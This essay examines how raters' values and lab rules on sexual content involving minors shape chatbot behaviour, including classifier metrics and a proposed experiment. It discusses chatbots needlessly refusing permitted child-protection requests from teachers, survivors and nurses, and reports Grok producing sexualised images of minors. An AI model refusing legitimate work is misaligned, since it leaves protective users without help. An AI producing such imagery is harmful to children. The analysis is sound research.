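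Researchers at Meta raise a different objection, about the answers that people choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and emphasised self-expression. The models' range of values covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

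If a rater who wants religious comfort after a death sees four secular answers, they can only pick the least bad one, and the reward model never learns what was missing. Similarly, if all the candidate answers to the teacher's request are refusals, groups A and B will both choose a refusal, and their disagreement won't appear in the data. Hiring a more diverse team wouldn't help, because the new raters would be choosing from the same answers.

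Zhang and colleagues' simple remedy was to ask one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these answers also learned each type of preference better. Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

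Its main weakness here is coverage. None of the five countries is in Africa, so it can't show whether Kenyan raters would want different answers. The survey also used everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and people who disagree about religion may still agree about what a chatbot should refuse. For dangerous requests, a lab would have to limit how diverse the candidate answers could be, since some might themselves be harmful.

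OpenAI and Anthropic have instead asked the public about the rules chatbots should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from various countries to judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its Model Spec, and made some changes to the spec.

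This approach works well when AI graders apply written rules, because changing one rule can affect more training examples than any rater could label. The main objection is that the company still decides whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to act on. The method of asking can also change the result. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who deliberate together may reach different conclusions from people questioned separately.

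*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that raters' judgements enter the model, but that managers and clients often choose which values take priority. Even if a lab hires a representative team of raters, its guidelines could leave them no room to disagree.

### Keeping disagreement instead of voting it away

Other proposals keep the same raters but use their judgements differently. Ali and colleagues describe earlier work on models that predict each rater's judgement separately, which can recover minority views that a majority vote would lose. In one version, jury learning, the developer chooses which kinds of raters make up the "jury" whose predicted judgements count. For the teacher's request, a developer could see that a jury drawn from group A would probably favour refusing and one from group B would probably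 favour answering. In an ordinary reward model, whose judgements count depends on which raters happened to be working the month the ratings were collected.

The main objection is that someone still has to select the jury. Making the choice visible lets people argue about it, but the developer still has to decide whether parents, teachers or abuse survivors should have more seats. The method also needs many judgements from each person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five answers each, far too few to predict an individual's views. Filling the gaps with demographic averages would again ignore that members of a group often disagree with one another.

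Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. They also considered separate or adjustable models for groups with different values. But they noted that such models could still affect people outside the group, and that someone would have to decide which groups get one and how their members could opt out.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty in training with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot gives each answer about as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. In tests on two fairly small models, the change reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29% and 41%.

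That makes sense when someone asks for a drink recommendation and either tea or coffee would do. It works less well when the chatbot is deciding whether to refuse a request. If it matched group B's preferences exactly, it would refuse the teacher's request 36% of the time, apparently at random. Anyone who was refused, whether a teacher or someone with worse intentions, could ask again.

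## The rules on sexual content involving minors

Raters have less room to apply their own views to sexual content involving minors than to most other subjects, because criminal law and company policy already settle many cases. The remaining cases often come from people who want to protect children or who are writing about abuse they suffered.

### What the law forbids

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and videos that show the sexual abuse of a child or present a child sexually. Many companies also use the term for AI-generated images. Grooming is conduct, and an adult can groom a child for months without sending anything sexual. Sexualising a minor means presenting someone under 18 as an object of sexual interest, which a writer can do without describing a sexual act.

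US federal law still uses the older term "child pornography" and applies it only to visual material. The definition covers photographs and videos of real people under 18, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that viewers could not distinguish from a real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on images made without any real child. Congress responded the next year with the current wording on computer-generated images and a separate ban on obscene drawings and cartoons. Neither the definition nor the separate ban covers written stories. Prosecutors can charge someone over a story under general obscenity law, but they must prove that the story is obscene, which they do not have to do for a photograph of abuse.

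Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 covers audio and images, including realistic images that represent a child. The European Union's 2011 directive also covers realistic images, but leaves written material to the member states. Germany, for example, punishes people who distribute written depictions of child abuse. A fictional story can therefore be a crime in one country and legal in another. AI-generated images have made such differences more important, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* acknowledges that these images expose gaps in legal definitions.

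### Why so few people may handle the material

For most kinds of harmful content, a lab can collect thousands of examples and pay freelancers to label them. It can't do this with images of child sexual abuse, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the images also revictimise the children they show. US law gives a defence to someone who comes across one or two such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but this doesn't help a company building a dataset.

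US law also prohibits probing a model's weaknesses with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). A lab therefore can't pay hundreds of people to provoke a model into producing abusive images, as Anthropic did for other harms in 2022. OpenAI has supported a bill in New York that would give companies legal protection for some of this work.

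The US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material, so labs have more legal freedom to work with text. OpenAI could ask raters to label written passages about abuse, but the Sama image pilot involved material that may have been illegal even to collect.

Few companies can build tools to detect new abusive images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such commercial classifiers, and even fewer products for detecting grooming. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier, free to approved organisations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

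Ordinary raters play little part in this system. OpenAI says its own trained experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. These experts can correct false alarms, but they don't see anything the classifier missed.

### The labs' written rules

A usage policy sets rules for how customers may use a product. OpenAI's Model Spec instead describes how the model should behave, so it is closer to what a rater or AI grader would apply.

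OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as grooming, sexualising children, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images to get money or more images. The rules protect everyone under 18. OpenAI reports apparent CSAM and other child sexual abuse conduct to NCMEC.

In 2025 OpenAI said it banned anyone who tried to generate or upload sexual material involving minors. It now has a milder response for at least some cases. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that when OpenAI's systems flag an attempt, ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure and a report to the police. People flagged by mistake would lose one conversation and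 a day's access instead of their account.

OpenAI intended the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), partly as guidelines for researchers and data labelers creating data for RLHF. In a later edition, OpenAI (2025) made sexual content involving minors the only category that the model must never produce. The ban covers fiction and content written in code or another language. The model also may not "introduce, elaborate on, endorse, justify" such content or suggest other ways to find it. It may discuss the subject factually, without graphic detail, in educational material and personal accounts of abuse.

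OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found that the "red line" principles, the document's firmest commitments, had not changed.

Other labs have similar bans. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans AI-generated CSAM, grooming, and sexualising minors in fiction or roleplay, and counts anyone under 18 as a minor regardless of local law. Anthropic's constitution makes generating CSAM one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation. It also allows Google to make exceptions to its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.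 Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models ban exploiting children and failing to report CSAM.

All of these policies are stricter than US criminal law on fiction. They also settle some cases that raters from different backgrounds might judge differently. The age of consent is 18 in Kenya, 16 in many American states and 14 in Germany, so raters might disagree about a sex scene between two 17-year-olds, but the labs' rules prohibit it in all three places.

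### The rule as a classifier category

The taxonomy behind OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier put sexual content involving minors in category S3, and medical and sex-education material in S0. The classifier had no separate output for S0, so it had to learn from raters' labels to give a school leaflet about abuse a low S3 score.

In one experiment, OpenAI's system selected about 2,000 texts for labelling in each of three rounds. Across all three rounds, about 145 of the selected texts belonged in S3. Random selection would have given raters about 14, because 0.24% of ordinary customer texts belonged in S3.

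Markov and colleagues scored the classifier on how well it balanced two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

TP counts correct flags, FP counts false alarms and FN counts misses, as in OpenAI's audits of raters. Suppose 100,000 texts include 240 that belong in S3. A classifier that flags 270 texts, 216 of them correctly, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. If OpenAI lowered the score needed for a flag, the classifier might catch 228 of the 240 but flag 456 texts in total. Its recall would rise to 95% and its precision would fall to 50%.

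The score, known as AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible cut-off. A perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.0024 on ordinary traffic, because that is the share of texts in S3.

| Labelled training data | S3 score | S3 score with added training on unlabelled customer text |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.592 | 0.759 |
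| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| The same, plus 60,000 customer texts | 0.911 | 0.936 |

The score rose from 0.59 to 0.91 in the ordinary version. Labelled customer texts account for only about two-fifths of the increase, and synthetic examples account for the rest. The last column shows the effect of a technique that helps the model learn features common to public and customer text. The technique needed no extra labels and, with public data alone, helped nearly as much as the synthetic examples did.

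These scores are probably less precise than three decimal places suggest. OpenAI measured them on about 5,500 customer texts. If it chose those texts at random, only about 13 would have belonged in S3, and ranking one or two of them differently could have changed the scores noticeably.

OpenAI has since replaced this classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to a newer model, omni-moderation-latest, and warns that it does not replace dedicated CSAM detection. The model's "sexual/minors" category covers text only. For images, OpenAI uses hash-matching to find known abuse material and classifiers to find new material. According to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time.

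In early tests, OpenAI's new image classifier found about as many abusive images as the existing system while sending 48% fewer images to reviewers, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing how the classifier was built and tested, its accuracy across demographic groups, and its known limitations. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, no earlier tool of this kind had come with such detail.

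### Requests that the rules decide badly

The 2025 Model Spec clearly allows the teacher's lesson on grooming, because it is educational and needn't be graphic. The teacher's second request, for examples of an abuser's messages, is harder to judge because the chatbot would be writing what an abuser says to a child, and OpenAI might count that as elaborating on the abuse.

Another example in the Spec suggests a compromise. OpenAI says the chatbot should refuse to help a shoplifter avoid getting caught, but should tell a shop owner which methods to watch for, even though a thief could misuse the answer. By the same reasoning, the chatbot could explain that groomers often use flattery and ask children to keep secrets, without writing a whole conversation. But the shoplifting example comes from a section about assuming good intentions, and OpenAI treats sexual content involving minors more strictly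 than theft.

Ratings of sex education material also depend on what the rater considers graphic. One rater might find a puberty lesson that names parts of the body too explicit for eleven-year-olds, while another might think the lesson would be useless without the names. Who is asking can matter too. OpenAI bans exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content, so material suitable for a teacher's notes may be unsuitable for a pupil.

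The rule works worst for some survivors. Suppose a woman is preparing a court statement about abuse she suffered as a child and asks the chatbot to correct the grammar. The exception covers non-graphic personal accounts, but a court statement may need to be explicit. The Spec lets the model edit some restricted content, such as sensitive personal data, when the user supplies it, but not sexual content involving minors, so the chatbot should refuse to correct an explicit paragraph. OpenAI has a reason to forbid this, because an abuser could present abusive writing as testimony, but the survivor loses help with what may be the most important part of her statement.

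A classifier could make things worse by flagging her statement. Markov and colleagues found that the word "her" alone could raise their classifier's score for sexual content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse. OpenAI also advises developers to refer people to services that help remove sexual images of them as children.

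A paediatric nurse who asks which injuries may indicate abuse should get an answer, even though the 2025 rule mentions education but not medicine. Requests from a therapist treating a patient who is attracted to children are harder to judge. The chatbot could describe treatments, but summarising the patient's written fantasies would reproduce prohibited content, even for a clinical purpose.

The rules also restrict fiction. A student can probably get help with an essay on Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator abuses a 12-year-old girl. But the narrator justifies himself throughout, so a new chapter in his voice would break the ban on justifying abuse, even if it contained no sexual detail. In the Spec's example, a user asks for a story about a pupil's sexual relationship with a teacher. The model refuses, then offers a story about the consequences, without sexual detail.

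That example specifies a high-school freshman, who is usually 14 or 15. "Freshman" alone could also mean an 18-year-old at an American university. A Kenyan story might call a character a Form Two pupil, usually 15 or 16, and an American rater might not know how old that is. The rule sets the age limit at 18 but gives no method for estimating a character's age when the author hasn't stated it.

If the lab penalises missing a minor nine times as heavily as wrongly flagging an adult, a rater is safer flagging any character with more than a 10% chance of being under 18. This would catch more abusive stories, but it would also flag many romances between university students.

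No published benchmark appears to measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests of these kinds. General tests of over-refusal are too broad. OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, has a category for sexual content but none for requests about children. A low overall error rate could also hide the problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 50 of 100,000 harmless texts, all among the 200 about protecting children. Its overall error rate would be 0.05%, but it would block a quarter of the texts about protecting children.

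Testing how a chatbot handles harmless requests on this subject should be easier than testing whether it will produce abusive images. A lab can write hundreds of requests like those a teacher, survivor or nurse might make without creating any illegal material.

### When the written rules are looser than raters' views

A company's rules on child safety can permit chatbot behaviour that many raters would probably reject. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual", but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

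Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, according to the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Under the standards, an acceptable answer was not necessarily an ideal one, so a rater might still have been free to prefer another in a comparison. But a rater who marked a romantic reply to a child as a violation would have been wrong according to the written standard.

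The following month Business Insider reported on revised instructions that Meta's contractors were using to train its chatbot. These prohibited romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or the chatbot was playing one, and any content that encouraged child sexual abuse. The chatbot could still discuss abuse. Contractors would have had to label some answers differently even if their own opinions had not changed. OpenAI also treats romantic roleplay as a particular risk for teenagers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists it, along with graphic sexual content, among the subjects of policies that OpenAI wrote for developers in March 2026.

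xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but allows much more sexual content for adults than its rivals do. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers in September 2025. Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told the publication that a company that doesn't draw a firm line around sexual content will face more grey areas. The workers who review the output also have to deal with those grey areas.

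xAI's policy prohibits sexualising children, and the raters probably agreed with it. Yet at the end of December 2025, Grok produced sexualised images of minors for users of the social network X, and a post from Grok's account acknowledged lapses in safeguards.

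## Whether raters' awareness of child exploitation changes what chatbots refuse

Raters who know an unusual amount about child exploitation might judge more material inappropriate than other raters would under the same guidelines. A chatbot trained on their ratings might then refuse more requests involving children, including harmless ones. No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence, though there is evidence on most of the steps.

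Raters may be aware of child exploitation because they live where it is a prominent risk, because their job trained them in how abusers behave, or because reading about abuse all day has made them wary. Only the first of these comes from a rater's background, since the job can give anyone the other two.

The claim that raters' awareness of child exploitation changes what chatbots refuse depends on five premises: the raters were unusually aware of it, such awareness makes people flag more content, people from different backgrounds differ on this subject, the guidelines left room for personal judgement, and the labels affected the chatbot in a way that lasted through later training. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have about a 17% chance of being true.

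### Whether the raters were unusually aware

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) estimates from a 2020–21 survey that 26.8% of Kenyan internet users aged 12 to 17 experienced sexual abuse or exploitation through digital technology in a single year. The average across 21 countries was 18%. INTERPOL's *Ground-breaking insights into the risk of online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2021), a summary from the same research project, gave a range of 5–13% for Kenya. The newer estimate includes children who received unwanted sexual images or videos, about 20% of those surveyed, whom the older range probably left out.

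Kenya isn't exceptional even by the higher figure. The estimate is 42.5% for the Philippines and 38.5% for Uganda, but 9% for neighbouring Tanzania. If a high rate of abuse made raters more aware, the Filipinos who ranked InstructGPT's answers would be a better example than the Kenyans who labelled passages. UNICEF Innocenti warns against comparing countries this way, because children report more abuse where they recognise it and feel able to talk about it. The survey did not cover the United States, so it isn't evidence that Kenyan raters knew more than American ones.

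Abuse can also be common without adults knowing much about it. Safe Online's *Protecting Kenya's Children from Online Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2023), which draws on the national study *Disrupting Harm in Kenya* (ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, 2021), says public awareness of the problem in Kenya is low. *1.2 million children in Kenya have experienced online sexual exploitation and abuse* (Naliaka, 2026) reports that about a third of the affected children told nobody. Those who did tell someone most often told friends, and only 5.9% told their mothers. The survey also covers a younger generation than the workers. Mophat Okinyi and Alex Kairu, two of the workers who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama, were both 28 in 2023.

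The workers seem unlikely to have received thorough training in child protection. OpenAI told TheWrap it had understood that specially trained workers would handle sensitive information, but the workers say nobody adequately warned them what they would be reading.

The evidence for acquired vigilance is much better. Okinyi told Rowe that he had begun projecting "paranoid narratives" on to people around him. He told The Wall Street Journal's podcast that he avoided getting close to his stepdaughter because seeing a child brought back what he had read. A reporter interviewed in Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, who was used to talking to moderators of images and videos, took a while to understand how text alone could do this.

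The first premise is therefore plausible for the workers who read sexual passages. They were one of three teams, perhaps a dozen people. But their vigilance came from the work, and an American who read the same passages for months might well have developed it too.

### Whether awareness leads to more flags

Police officers and moderators who look at abuse material often become suspicious of other people. For *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023) interviewed seven British police analysts who search seized devices for images of child abuse. The analysts described constantly looking for signs of abuse in everyday life, and one regretted misjudging somebody. Another saw a toddler falling from a climbing frame and reached out, but then let the child fall for fear of how touching someone else's child would look.

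*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) describes similar experiences among commercial moderators, based on interviews with 11 people from eight countries who had moderated child sexual abuse material. Being near children made some of them think of the material and worry about the children's welfare, and a couple had started to avoid children.

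Some of this wariness can outlast the job. *International health and wellness of online child sexual exploitation police personnel* surveyed people who had left such police units. About two-thirds of those who answered the question had noticed changes in themselves since leaving, with some becoming less cynical and others more so. One respondent admitted seeing certain men with children as potential threats, but said they would never act on that thought without some other reason for concern. A suspicious rater might similarly hesitate to flag a passage without evidence in the text.

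Long exposure can also blunt people's reactions. *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* found desensitisation in the accounts of 12 of 22 law enforcement staff, and protectiveness or mild paranoia in those of five. One investigator had felt physically sick at first but after a few weeks could "happily eat sandwiches" while working. These counts reflect what came up in interviews, so they can't show which effect is more common. Someone who becomes calmer at work can also become more anxious at the playground.

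People who feel less disgust may still label material the same way, because they can still recognise a crime. None of these studies measured whether participants flagged more or less than other people would have. The closest evidence comes from Deepak Kumar and others, who found that people who often saw toxic posts aimed at others were less likely to call a post toxic. That counts against the second premise, although most of those posts had nothing to do with children.

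It also matters whether awareness makes raters better at telling harmful text from harmless text or simply quicker to flag. Psychologists separate the two using signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of harmful texts that a rater flags, F is the share of harmless texts the rater flags by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. A higher d′ means that the rater can tell the two apart better. A rater can also flag more of everything without any change in d′. These invented raters show the difference:

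| Rater | Grooming messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Knowledgeable | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Vigilant | 91% | 37% | 1.68 |
| Desensitised | 63% | 9% | 1.68 |

The knowledgeable and vigilant raters catch almost the same share of grooming messages, but the vigilant rater flags nearly four times as many harmless ones. Only the vigilant rater fits the claim about over-refusal. Someone who knew how groomers behave could see that the teacher's lesson protects children and approve it, so hiring more knowledgeable raters might make a chatbot less likely to refuse.

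Some of the law enforcement staff found images of child abuse harder to look at once they had children, so parents might flag more than other raters. But Spence and Bifulco heard that moderators often left the job when they had children or planned to. They also suspected that people who couldn't switch off their emotions did not last long. If so, a team that has done this work for years would have fewer parents and more people who can detach themselves, which could make its labels less cautious over time.

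### Where countries agree and disagree

The third premise matters mainly for local knowledge. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Participants imagined seeing a harmful post and said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers put everyone's answers on a common scale and averaged the two amounts. The survey covered 66 types of content, each rated about 100 times in each country.

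People in all eight countries considered child exploitation among the worst content. On the American scale, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait. Raters from any of these countries would probably flag it, so their backgrounds should make little difference.

There was much less agreement about "minor sexualization", which can be milder. The countries that ranked it highest and lowest were 45 places apart, tied for the largest gap in the study. Vietnam and Indonesia ranked it lower than most of the others did. This supports the idea that backgrounds matter in borderline cases, but the ranks exaggerate the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues found that severity rose roughly exponentially with rank:

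$$y = A\,e^{kx}$$

Here y is the severity score, x is the rank counted from the least severe type, and A and k are constants for each country. Moving up 45 places multiplies the severity score by about 3.7 in the United States, where k is 0.029, but only doubles it in India, where k is 0.015. Chance also affects the ranks, since a 10% error in one type's average score would move it about three places in the American ranking and six in the Indian one. A gap of 45 places is too large to be due to chance alone, but it is one of the two largest out of 66.

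Raters label content rather than ranking types of it. Someone who ranks sexualised posts about minors 50th out of 66 may still think they break the rules, and would then give them the same label as someone who ranks them fifth.

Four of the countries also appear in UNICEF Innocenti's survey, which allows a rough check on whether people take harm to children more seriously where more children report it:

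| Country | Children reporting abuse through technology in a year | Median severity rank of harms to vulnerable groups (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 42.5% | 9 |
| Brazil | 18.5% | 9 |
| Indonesia | 8.8% | 16 |
| Vietnam | 6.1% | 18 |

The pattern fits the idea that raters' local knowledge affects their judgments, but with only four countries, an order this neat would appear by chance about one time in 12. UNICEF Innocenti's warning about comparing countries also applies here, and the "vulnerable groups" category covers more than online abuse. Even if the link is real, public concern may lead children to report more abuse, rather than abuse raising public concern.

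American participants gave these harms the most severe median rank of any country, 5.5. Participants in Egypt, the only African country in the study, gave them the least severe, 18.5. Egypt is a poor guide to Kenya, but these results don't suggest that replacing American raters with African ones would make a chatbot more cautious about children. Jiang and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their answers, and they warn against using cultural stereotypes to explain the differences.

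### How much judgement the guidelines left

OpenAI had separate categories for sexual content involving minors and for educational material. Whether vigilant or detached, a Sama worker would have had to choose the same label for most of the passages that the workers describe, such as those about the rape of a child. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's researchers also reviewed passages before sending them to Nairobi. They may have removed some that didn't fit the categories.

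Still, Markov and colleagues acknowledge that raters' different social and cultural backgrounds make some labelling decisions subjective. In this category, raters had to judge how old a character was, whether a lesson had become too explicit to count as educational, and whether a passage was sexual.

The last of these matters most for grooming. OpenAI defined sexual content as text that depicts "explicit or implicit sexual behavior". In a story, an adult might praise a child's maturity, offer a gift and ask the child to keep their chats secret. A rater who knows how abusers groom children could see this as implicitly sexual, while another might see only a friendly adult. But if OpenAI's instructions told raters to ignore anything without a sexual act or suggestion, the first rater would have had no suitable label, and their knowledge would not have affected the classifier.

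The fourth premise therefore holds for a small share of passages. The share is larger if workers were too rushed to look up the rules, as the higher reported quotas suggest, and smaller if calibration sessions settled most of the hard cases.

### Whether the labels reached the chatbot and lasted

A few unusual labels can matter in a rare category. In Markov and colleagues' labelling experiment, each round of about 2,000 selected texts included roughly 48 in the category for sexual content involving minors. Suppose a round also included 50 borderline texts, and a vigilant team flagged ten more of them than an ordinary team did. The category would grow by about a fifth. Ten extra labels would barely change a category with thousands of examples.

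OpenAI's audits might have caught some of these. If an auditor checked ten of the 58 flagged texts at random, there would be an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the extra ten. But an auditor who was equally cautious, or who preferred to be safe on this subject, would have agreed with the label and left it in place.

The extra labels would first have made the classifier more cautious. They could then have affected ChatGPT only through filtering, because the Sama workers did not compare ChatGPT's answers.

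It is even less clear whether any effect has lasted, because OpenAI has since replaced the classifier and changed how it trains its models. It could have trained newer classifiers on the old labels, but it has not said so. OpenAI would have good reason to correct or drop any old label that conflicted with a current rule.

The fifth premise is more plausible for people who rank chatbot answers. Ali and colleagues found that differences between groups of raters carry over into a trained model, though the effects were small. A vigilant rater who consistently preferred refusals could influence a reward model in the same way. But nobody has shown that the people doing this work were especially aware of child exploitation. The best evidence of vigilance is about the Sama workers, who are not the people covered by the best evidence that raters influence answers.

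### Other reasons for caution about children

Company policy is the most direct explanation for a chatbot's caution about child exploitation, and a lab could produce that caution even if its raters had no unusual awareness of the subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all banned sexual content involving minors, although their early raters came from quite different places, so the raters' nationalities are unlikely to be the reason for the bans. Policy best explains refusals of prohibited requests. It explains less well why a chatbot would refuse a permitted lesson about grooming, unless the training or filters applied the rule too broadly.

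A filter can block more harmless texts without any change in its labels. In the earlier example, lowering the classifier's cut-off to catch 12 more abusive texts would roughly quadruple the number of harmless texts blocked. A user could not tell whether a refusal came from a lower cut-off or from cautious raters.

The law explains caution about images better than caution about text, because countries differ on whether written depictions are illegal. But a company that serves users worldwide may find it simpler to apply one strict rule everywhere.

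Companies also fear scandals. Before ChatGPT, several chatbots embarrassed their makers within days of launch. The Wall Street Journal cites Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Microsoft's Tay, which Microsoft quickly took offline. Failures involving children can be even more damaging. Naliaka reports that Meta agreed to pay a coalition of US states $16.7 billion to settle claims that it had harmed children's mental health and illegally collected their data. That case was about social media, but it gives any technology company a reason to refuse doubtful requests from or about children.

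Recent events fit these explanations better than they fit the claim about raters. Meta tightened its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them, with no known change of raters. xAI's raters probably disapproved of sexualised images of minors, but Grok still produced them.

The explanations can also work together. Labels from vigilant raters might make a classifier slightly too sensitive, and a low cut-off chosen for fear of scandal would then turn this oversensitivity into many more refusals. If awareness matters, it may matter most among the child-safety specialists who write the rules and check doubtful cases, because one of their decisions can affect far more answers than a single rater's label.

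### An experiment that could test the claim

A good test would measure awareness directly. Researchers could recruit raters in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, give them a short quiz on the warning signs of grooming, and survey how suspicious they are of strangers. They could then check whether knowledge or suspicion predicts a rater's labels better than nationality does. Raters could also choose to disclose whether they are parents, survivors or child-protection workers.

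Each rater would judge the same 100 requests, none of which would contain abusive material. Half would be harmless, like the teacher's lesson, a nurse's question about injuries, or a survivor asking where to find help. The other half would contain subtle warning signs, such as an adult asking how to get time alone with a neighbour's child. Child-protection specialists would agree on the right answers in advance, so the researchers could tell whether raters were better at recognising warning signs or just flagged more requests overall.

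The researchers would randomly give half the raters a course on child protection and the other half an equally long course on an unrelated subject. They would also randomly give each rater either detailed guidelines or a two-sentence rule. If awareness changes ratings only under the two-sentence rule, a lab could remove that effect by writing detailed guidelines.

Acquired vigilance is harder to study, because it would be wrong to make people read about abuse just to see how it affects them. Researchers could instead follow people who had already accepted moderation jobs, testing them before they started and every month afterwards. They would need to keep testing those who quit. Otherwise the group might seem to become desensitised simply because its most sensitive members had left.

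The study would have to be large, because raters differ so much in strictness. The number needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

where d is the difference the researchers want to detect and s is the standard deviation of raters' individual flagging rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If raters varied as much in strictness as those in Homan and colleagues' study, and flagged about half of the requests on average, s would be about 26 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 105 raters per group, and a five-point difference about 420. Giving each rater more requests would hardly help, since most of the variation is between people. Testing the same raters before and after the course would probably reduce the number needed.

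The researchers would then train several copies of one model on each group's judgements, because two training runs on identical data can give slightly different results. They would use the same number of ratings and the same settings for each group. They would test every copy on new requests, without any outside filter, and count both needless refusals and harmful answers. They would then put all the copies through the same later safety training, in which an AI grader applies written rules, and test them again. If the groups' copies no longer differed at this stage, that would suggest that raters' awareness has little effect on a finished chatbot.

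OpenAI and Sama might be able to test part of the claim much more cheaply. If they still have the Sama labels with dates and anonymous worker numbers, they could ask new auditors to judge a sample of passages from the project's first and last months without seeing the original labels. By the end, the workers would have flagged more passages than the auditors did if they had become more vigilant, and fewer if they had become desensitised. The comparison would have to allow for the passages getting longer during the project, and the auditors would need proper protection because they would be reading the same material that harmed the workers.
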